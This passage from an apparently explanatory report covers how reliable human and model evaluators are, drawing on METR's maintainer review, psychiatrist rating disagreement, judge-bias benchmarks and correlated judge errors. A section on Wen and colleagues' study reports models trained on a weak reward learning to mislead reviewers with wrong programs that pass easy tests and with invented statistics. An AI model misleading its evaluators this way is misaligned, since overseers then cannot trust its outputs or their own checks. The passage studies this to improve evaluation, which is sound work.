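2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate that rater's sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the share of good items.
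3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities as the labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 starts from the odds that any given item is good. An acceptance by a rater with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* multiplies those odds by *s* / (1 − *c*), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − *s*) / *c*.

Suppose half of all items are good. One rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and two others have 0.6 for both. If the careful rater rejects an item and the other two accept it, the odds that it is good are

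1 × (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.12

which is a probability of about 11%. The majority would have accepted the item.

The method assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, the raters' errors are independent. The first assumption fails when an item has no single right answer. The second fails when raters share a blind spot. If two raters miss the same kind of fault and a third catches it, the agreement between the first two raises their estimated reliability, and the model estimates a higher error rate for the third.

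### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how the people who run software projects judge patches that pass tests. Four maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Together their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

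The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, and asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests. The maintainers either approved each patch for merging into the project or requested changes and gave a reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

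In the main analysis, METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores.

Part of this gap comes from the reviewers. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers approved only 68%.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The test scores stay the same because every human patch passes the tests. After the adjustment, the average gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would still not be merged.

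The adjustment treats the maintainers as a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so it allows for fit patches that they reject but not for unfit ones that they approve. If they also approved 10% of unfit patches, a merge rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were fit to merge, rather than the 50% that the adjustment gives.

The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so dividing 34% by the true rate could give anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

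It is also not clear that the other 32% is noise. A maintainer reviewing an old patch may apply today's standards, or may ask for a small change that the original reviewer didn't care about. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But they may have recognised some patches from their own projects, which would have raised the approval rate. When METR loosened its definition of success to the 80% mark, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

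The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue, some because they broke other code, and some because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two kinds are false acceptances by the benchmark's own standard. Patches of the third kind may work correctly, but the maintainers rejected them for failing requirements that the tests didn't cover.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit of the benchmark would suggest. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and the sample is too small to establish how often the tests make this error.

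The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when released.

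Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often two maintainers of the same project would disagree. The 68% figure is the only measure of the maintainers' consistency.

### When experts hold different standards

Mental health reviewers may lack the shared conventions that a project's maintainer can appeal to. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other problems. After a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

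The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. For a single rater, the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

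The lowest value was for "boundaries", which concerns how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a response needed to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. A only required that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

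Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that adjudication can't resolve it. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and pressing them further might replace independent judgment with conformity. They understood the rubric but had different clinical philosophies, so agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible position. Expert B also said that "there's no blood test for a good response", whereas adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer to find.

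This is convincing for boundaries. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives 3, which neither of them believes is right. Dawid and Skene's method wouldn't fix this either. C gave nearly every response the same score, so the method would treat C's ratings as almost uninformative, even if C had the better standard.

Still, the organisers could have settled the dispute by deciding whether a response must include an explicit reminder. Reviewers could then have applied the rule consistently. The decision wouldn't show which rule is better for patients, but the people who set the task would be making the choice openly, so others could challenge it, instead of leaving it hidden in an average.

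The evidence that the remaining disagreement is principled is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own ratings a week later. The interviews took place after the rating, and people can give a tidier account of their decisions in hindsight. Some of the statistics could also have a simpler explanation. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper interprets as some raters scoring low when another scored high, but a constant gap between raters can make alpha negative on its own.

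The paper also presents C's high harm scores as part of a coherent, strict outlook, taking a high score to mean more harm. But it earlier describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If that description is right, C thought the responses were safe but poor.

Disagreement was somewhat greater where the stakes were higher. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. The paper's abstract ranks disagreement highest on suicide and self-harm, but it was marginally higher on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The study had three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows only that such disagreement can happen among qualified people. Jafari and colleagues ask for replication before anyone generalises.

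### Agreement without accuracy

Experts elsewhere in medicine have agreed far more closely. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected reports from 16 language models and 60 practising physicians on 60 real outpatient cases. Five senior specialists, who didn't know which reports came from models, scored the diagnoses, prescriptions and advice. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.748 to 0.940 across nine dimensions.

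These figures are for the average of five raters, so the psychiatrists' single-rater figures are the wrong comparison. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Back-calculation gives a reliability of about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single specialist in Chinese medicine, which is still above the psychiatrists' 0.09 to 0.30.

The outputs probably explain part of the difference, because the ICC rises when outputs vary widely in quality and some models in this study were very bad. BianCang gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including a kidney case and a breast cancer case, which any specialist would mark down. Agreement on the physicians' reports alone was lower for every dimension. For prescriptions, the five-rater ICC was 0.668, equivalent to about 0.29 for a single rater, which is close to the psychiatrists' best.

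High agreement also did not establish that the scores were right. The specialists rated the strongest models above the physicians, and DeepSeek-R1 beat the average physician in 58 of 60 cases. But when Xie and colleagues compared the prescriptions directly, they found that most of the leading models had prescribed more ingredients and larger total doses than the physicians. Some prescriptions included costly ginseng, or even pangolin scales, which come from a protected animal. The physicians tended to keep treatment affordable and to plan follow-up visits where they could adjust it.

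A departure from what physicians do may not be a mistake, but the five specialists were reading reports, which don't show whether the patient recovered. Raters with the same training can agree that a prescription suits a diagnosis even if it wouldn't help the patient. Testing the accuracy of the specialists' scores would require comparing them with something outside the panel, such as what happened to the patients.

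### Outputs that persuade

Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer because it is convincing. An influential early experiment on this problem studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. The reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's approval, since asking a person to rate every output would cost too much. A model trained this way might learn to give correct answers or only convincing ones.

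Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models of the time, each with 7 billion parameters. In the programming experiment, ten students with Python experience judged whether programs solved difficult problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

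| Programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdict was wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Reviewers accepted a wrong program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, where the reviewers' specificity fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. Overall, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

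Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, a wrong program could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers had to rely more on testing.

For programs, the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval, though people often describe this result as the effect of training on human approval itself. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, their reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between reviewers. But the reward directly favoured programs that pass easy tests, whether or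 not they pass hard ones, so it is not very surprising that reviewers who write easy tests then missed the faults.

The study's other experiments came closer to real human approval because they used reward models trained on people's judgments. Reviewers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, while a model argued for one of them. Training the arguing model with one reward model raised the reviewers' error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%. Training it with another raised the rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence, such as statistics that supported the wrong answer.

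The reviewers in these experiments were in a hurry, and with only ten programmers, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). A model trained on the benchmark's full tests misled reviewers far less often when it was wrong, and its programs improved, so the harm came from a weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The exact percentages are weak evidence of how reviewers would do with the much larger models of 2026, or with a whole day to spend, but they do show how much worse the same people can do on the next model's outputs.

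### Checking mathematics that models write

Limited time and expertise hampered mathematicians reviewing an AI proof in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. Two weeks later, specialists still found the 166-page proof almost unreadable, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the proof didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

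Few of the experts thought the proof was wrong, however, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean that compiled, which meant it had passed a proof checker. People still had to confirm that the Lean code matched the paper.

The written proof and the Lean code don't match, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). In one place, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean statement it cites, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the 166 pages that specialists struggled through have still not been completely checked.

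On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, so only a reader can check the other 400 or so. Three manuscripts were soon withdrawn. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a report in *Scientific American* that experts had found a significant error, whereas news.at's *Mathematik und KI* says that OpenAI withdrew them after an internal check. The three withdrawals reflect only mistakes found in the first two days, so three in 700 isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

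Many of these manuscripts have few qualified reviewers. Infobae also cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians also have their own work to do, and a model can produce a manuscript in far less time than a specialist needs to referee it.

Expert reviewers have always missed some errors, even at a human pace. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his field. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of his own that a journal had published in 2023, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. This division of labour worked well because an expert can often confirm a specific mistake much faster than he could have found it. His count doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed.

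The Proofs and Prompts post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives larger numbers, for papers on arXiv, a preprint server that doesn't referee submissions. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had a counterexample that meant reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error that was easy to fix. For 137 papers from August and September, the figures were 1.5% (only two papers) and 16%. The post's author, Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, says many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may explain the drop.

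Some proofs are too long for this kind of help to make human checking practical. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. It hasn't released the proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released. CNA's commentary *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages. Someone who checked 20 pages every day would need about 34 years to finish. Dividing the pages among many specialists would be faster, but someone would still have to check that the parts fit together. With a complete Lean proof, people could read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

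## How model judges reach verdicts and where they err

In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) put 47 questions about women's health to 22 models and collected 3,100 answers. Two language models graded the answers. A clinician who spent five minutes on each would need about 260 hours to grade them all once.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task, the output and grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric. Most judges are general-purpose models that write a reply to this prompt, while reward models return only a number.

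Model judges work in three formats. In the single-score format, the judge gives each output a score, as in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), where judges rate mathematical solutions on a three-point scale. In the pairwise format, the judge chooses between two outputs. *TrustJudge* (2025) prompts the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, and to write a short explanation followed by a letter in square brackets for the better answer or a tie. In the criterion-by-criterion format, the judge decides separately whether an output meets each item in a rubric.

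WHBench uses a rubric of 23 criteria. The judge receives the question, the experts' reference answers, a checklist for that question and the model's answer, but not the model's name. The judge has to mark each criterion as failed unless the answer clearly meets it.

A program then turns the judge's reply into a number. For a single score or a pairwise choice, it just finds the score or the letter in the reply. For WHBench, it adds up fixed points for each criterion, so the judge's arithmetic mistakes can't affect the result. The totals run from −58 to 92, and the program rescales them to a percentage. An answer with 80% or more counts as correct.

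The points assigned to each criterion matter as much as the judge's verdicts. An answer gets 6 points if it contains no unsafe advice and loses 5 if it does, a difference of 11 points out of 150. An answer that failed only this criterion would score 93% and count as correct. Maurya and colleagues' claim that their penalties stop a dangerous answer from scoring well therefore holds only if the answer also fails several other criteria. A judge could be right about all 23 criteria and still label a dangerous answer correct, even when the rubric covers the error.

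### Verdicts that depend on irrelevant features

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judge's biases from its ordinary errors. A judge makes an ordinary error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36, and shows bias if it prefers a response giving 7 to a correct one because the wrong response is longer.

Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests for 12 biases. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and recorded which answer each judge chose. They then made an irrelevant change that favoured the worse answer and asked again. To test the effect of order, they showed the better answer first, then swapped the two. To test the effect of length, they had a model rewrite the answers so that the worse one was wordier, changing as little else as possible. In another test, they told the judge that most people preferred the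 worse answer.

The Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after such a change:

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the change)

The table shows six of the 18 judges. None of the 18 is a 2026 model, so the rates may be lower for the newest judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before changes | BSR, all biases | Length | Formatting | Order |
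|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% |

Prometheus did worst of the 18 judges, although its developers trained it specifically for judging. Judges with similar overall rates can have quite different weaknesses. Length misled o4-mini much more often than order did, and the reverse was true of Kimi K2.

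A model judge can look far more accurate than it is if it sees each pair of answers in only one order. Qwen3-8B chose the better answer in 86.4% of pairs when that answer came first. When the order was reversed, it misjudged 45.8% of the pairs it had first judged correctly, so it was right in both orders for only about 47% of all pairs.

Part of a judge's BSR can come from instability rather than bias. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, which is clear evidence of bias.

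The rates could also be too low for some judges. For most of the biases, the researchers kept only pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the change. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had accidentally made the better answer worse than the other, but it also removed pairs that fooled Gemini and might have fooled similar judges.

#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family. JudgeBiasBench doesn't test for it. High marks for those outputs don't prove self-preference, because the outputs may be better. A fair test compares the judge's marks for them with its marks for other outputs that people rated equally good. Hiding the models' names may not prevent the bias, since the judge may still favour a familiar style.

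The main judge in WHBench was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second with 67.1%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.1% and just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 66.8%. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came 14th and 15th, so the judge didn't favour every Claude model. But a bias of half a percentage point would be enough to explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, so Maurya and colleagues could have checked whether each judge gave its own family a larger margin than the other judge did, but they don't report this comparison.

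#### Fluent wrong answers

To test whether good writing hides mistakes from a judge, researchers can give it answers they know are wrong and count how many it accepts. The judge in Cai and colleagues' comparison accepted at least 40% of wrong mathematics answers. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges are often better at recognising correct answers than at catching incorrect ones.

Some signs of authority have less effect on stronger judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which judges favoured answers with citations, even invented ones. In JudgeBiasBench, adding citations or similar references to the worse answer overturned 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts but only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Confident wording overturned 5.9% of Claude's correct verdicts and 68.4% of Prometheus's. Some judges also accept outputs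 with no meaningful content.

### Grading what the judge can't solve

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A judge that can't factor a large number may still be able to check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Many answers have no such easy check, so the judge has to solve the problem itself or rely on how convincing the answer looks.

A judge can solve the problem first and use its own answer as the reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, this improved verdicts on questions the judge had answered correctly and made them worse on questions it had got wrong. Suppose a judge solves 70% of problems and accepts only outputs that match its own answer. If its successes are unrelated to those of the model it is judging, it accepts only 70% of that model's correct outputs. When both models make the same mistake, the judge accepts the wrong answer.

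#### What a reference answer changes

A correct reference answer can remove most of this difficulty. For the short factual questions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of a sample.

The gain was smaller but still clear in physics, where marks depend on more than a name or a date. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers to school and university textbook questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, so the results may not hold for real students. The error in the table is the average distance between the five judges' mean mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

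| What the judges had | Error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| The correct solution | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| A false solution | 0.316 | 0.772 |

The false solutions contained a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong sign or an extra factor of ten. The judges often followed them and marked down correct answers. The judges had the same instructions with false and correct solutions, so the rise from 0.083 to 0.316 comes from the solution alone. The judges without a solution had less strict instructions, which may explain part of the gap between 0.127 and 0.083.

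Judges can also ignore the reference answer they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and instructed judges to grade only by the reference supplied. On a set of science questions, random replacements reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. In another test, replacing the reference with an answer the judge itself had given barely affected accuracy, so the judges could follow the instruction when the reference agreed with their own answer.

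Judges may have rejected the random replacements because they were often absurd, and followed the false physics solutions because they were close to the truth. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell by 22 percentage points, compared with 49 for random ones. The more recent GPT-5 followed even the random references almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

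A prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) instructs the judge not to work out the answer itself. This prevents the judge from overruling a reliable answer key, but also from detecting a faulty one. A safer prompt might have the judge check separately whether the output matches the reference and whether the reference seems correct, with any conflict sent to a person.

### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

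A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it evaluates the same output. Repeatability and agreement between judges are easy to measure because they don't require trusted labels, but they don't show that a verdict is right.

The astronomy pilot in Mao (2026), *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, shows how much these measures can differ. It tests whether AI systems can propose research questions that astronomers later take up. A system generates a question using only papers published before a cutoff date. A judge then reads the abstracts of eight later papers and decides whether they answer the question, partly address it, pose it without resolving it or don't address it. Two human raters and five models labelled the same 90 questions.

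| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself, same prompt | 0.91–0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself, altered prompt | 0.57–0.68 |
| Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| Each of the five models with the professional annotators | 0.17–0.26 |
| The two human raters | 0.17 |

The two newest models agreed much less with the professional annotators than with each other. Each model had a kappa of 0.21 with the annotators, who counted as one rater. Checking only the agreement between the models would have made the labels look moderately reliable.

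Model judges can also agree because they favor or avoid the same labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a kappa of 0.71, but both almost never used the label "answered", which GPT-4.1 used for 25 of the 90 questions. The name of a label can affect verdicts too. When Mao replaced the names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, GPT-4.1 stopped using one of the four labels.

Mao blames the label definitions, because even careful people applied them differently. That is plausible, but the human agreement figure of 0.17 comes from a single pair of raters, one of whom was not an expert. Two specialists might agree more closely.

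Another of Mao's tests detects errors without human labels. GPT-4.1 judged that later research had engaged with 74% of the questions when it was given the papers retrieved for each one, and with 20% when it was given papers retrieved for a different question. A few of the mismatched papers may have been relevant by chance, but most of the 20% are probably false acceptances, even though GPT-4.1's verdicts are highly repeatable.

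### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often combine several judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

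Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number of independent votes is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges made different mistakes.

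When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires trusted labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone without them. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help on the main task, where it was right on 70.7% of items.

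Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with more clear-cut answers.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent votes.

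The effect on shared mistakes is large. If two judges are each wrong with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

If two judges each err on 8% of pairs (*q* = 0.08) and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%, more than seven times as many.

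A panel with more independent votes isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to a panel of six frontier judges, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The smaller models made different mistakes from the frontier judges, but they were also wrong much more often. The panel's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

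Correlated errors can also make a small difference between systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted as one observation.

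### Why rankings can be stable when labels aren't

The two judges in WHBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. They chose the same label for 51.6% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.238. But they ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Averaging can explain this. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is typically 20 percentage points too high or too low, and its errors on different questions are unrelated. Over 47 questions, its average score for a model will typically be off by only about 3 points (20/√47). The models' average scores ranged from 35% to 72%, so an error of that size wouldn't move most of them far in the ranking, but it could change the order of close models, such as those in second and fifth place, which were 3.5 points apart.

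Averaging two judges' scores doesn't remove errors they share. If both judges add ten points to every answer, the ranking stays the same but too many answers count as correct. If both add ten points only to long answers, they will agree on a ranking that favours wordy models. The rank correlation would be high in either case, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias. Comparing the judges' scores with clinicians' verdicts on a sample of the answers could reveal one. WHBench has reference answers from clinicians, but clinicians didn't grade all the models' answers.

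WHBench's results therefore support using either judge to separate much stronger models from much weaker ones, provided that a shared bias doesn't account for the gap. But because the two judges disagree on almost half of all answers, one judge's "correct" label isn't enough reason to give an answer to a patient. The share of answers labelled correct, such as 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, also depends too much on the judge to be quoted without naming the judge.

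Mao found the same contrast in astronomy. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo often chose different labels, but none reversed any of the four main conclusions about which systems did better. In three of the twelve checks, a judge gave both systems a rate of zero, so it couldn't distinguish them.

Scores can also look accurate when the ranking is useless. Yeadon and colleagues had models give marks out of 100 to 55 sets of physics essays. When the prompt included guidance and example essays with their marks, Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 25.1 marks to 3.4, but the judges' rankings still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. They had learned the typical mark without learning which essays people preferred. There may have been little to learn, since the human markers' rankings had an average correlation with one another of only 0.054.

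### Where judges do well

Model judges can come close to individual experts when the task is well defined. Given the correct solutions, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 0.065 on the physics questions, compared with 0.051 for human markers. The comparison favours the humans because the reference mark was usually the majority vote of those same markers. Models also ranked 1,400 physics plots much as people did, with correlations above 0.83. However, the models saw the code and notes that came before each plot, while the human markers saw only the finished submission.

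In the astronomy pilot, GPT-4.1 agreed with the professional annotators slightly better than the other human rater did. Replacing GPT-4.1 with that rater wouldn't have brought the labels closer to the professionals' labels, but this doesn't make GPT-4.1's labels reliable.

Judges are also cheap enough to grade every output instead of a small sample, and their repeatability is useful even when they are biased. If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at a steady rate, people can measure that rate on outputs with trusted labels and correct for it, although most evaluations don't explicitly model this error rate, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

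## Measuring a model judge's errors and correcting for them

Suppose a model judge grades 1,000 of a model's outputs and accepts 600. The 60% acceptance rate estimates the model's success rate. To use that estimate properly, people need to know what the judge measures, how far its results are off on average (bias), how much they vary when nothing has changed (variance), and under what conditions its calibration holds.

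### A judge's score as a reading

A model judge can explain its verdict, and someone relying on a single verdict can check the explanation. But people who use a score averaged over thousands of verdicts won't read all the explanations, so they need to know how far the judge's errors move the score from its true value.

A model judge's ratings can have little random error and still be poor predictors of the outcome someone cares about. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, used 183 experiments in which the news site Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Random noise made up only about 7% of the variation in the rating differences between headlines. But after Schultzberg allowed for noise, those differences explained only about 2% of the variation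 in the headlines' effect on clicks. Clear headlines aren't necessarily the ones people click, so this isn't a fault in the judge, but the ratings would be a poor guide for a publisher choosing headlines to attract readers.

A model judge can also give the same text different scores, as *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found by having judges score texts repeatedly. Averaging the repeated scores reduces this variation but not the judge's bias.

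The range of conditions matters because a judge's error rates, like any verifier's, depend on what it is grading. A calibration therefore describes one judge, using one prompt, on one kind of output.

### Correcting the pass rate

If people know a judge's error rates, they can correct its pass rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

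Let θ be the true share of good outputs, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the good outputs and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7.

| True success rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Pass rate |
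|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 60% |
| 75% | 675 | 75 | 75% |
| 90% | 810 | 30 | 84% |

The pass rate is right only at 75%, where the 75 bad outputs that the judge accepts exactly replace the 75 good ones that it rejects. Below that point there are more bad outputs to accept by mistake, so the reading is too high. Above it there are more good outputs to reject by mistake, so the reading is too low. In general the two kinds of error cancel when

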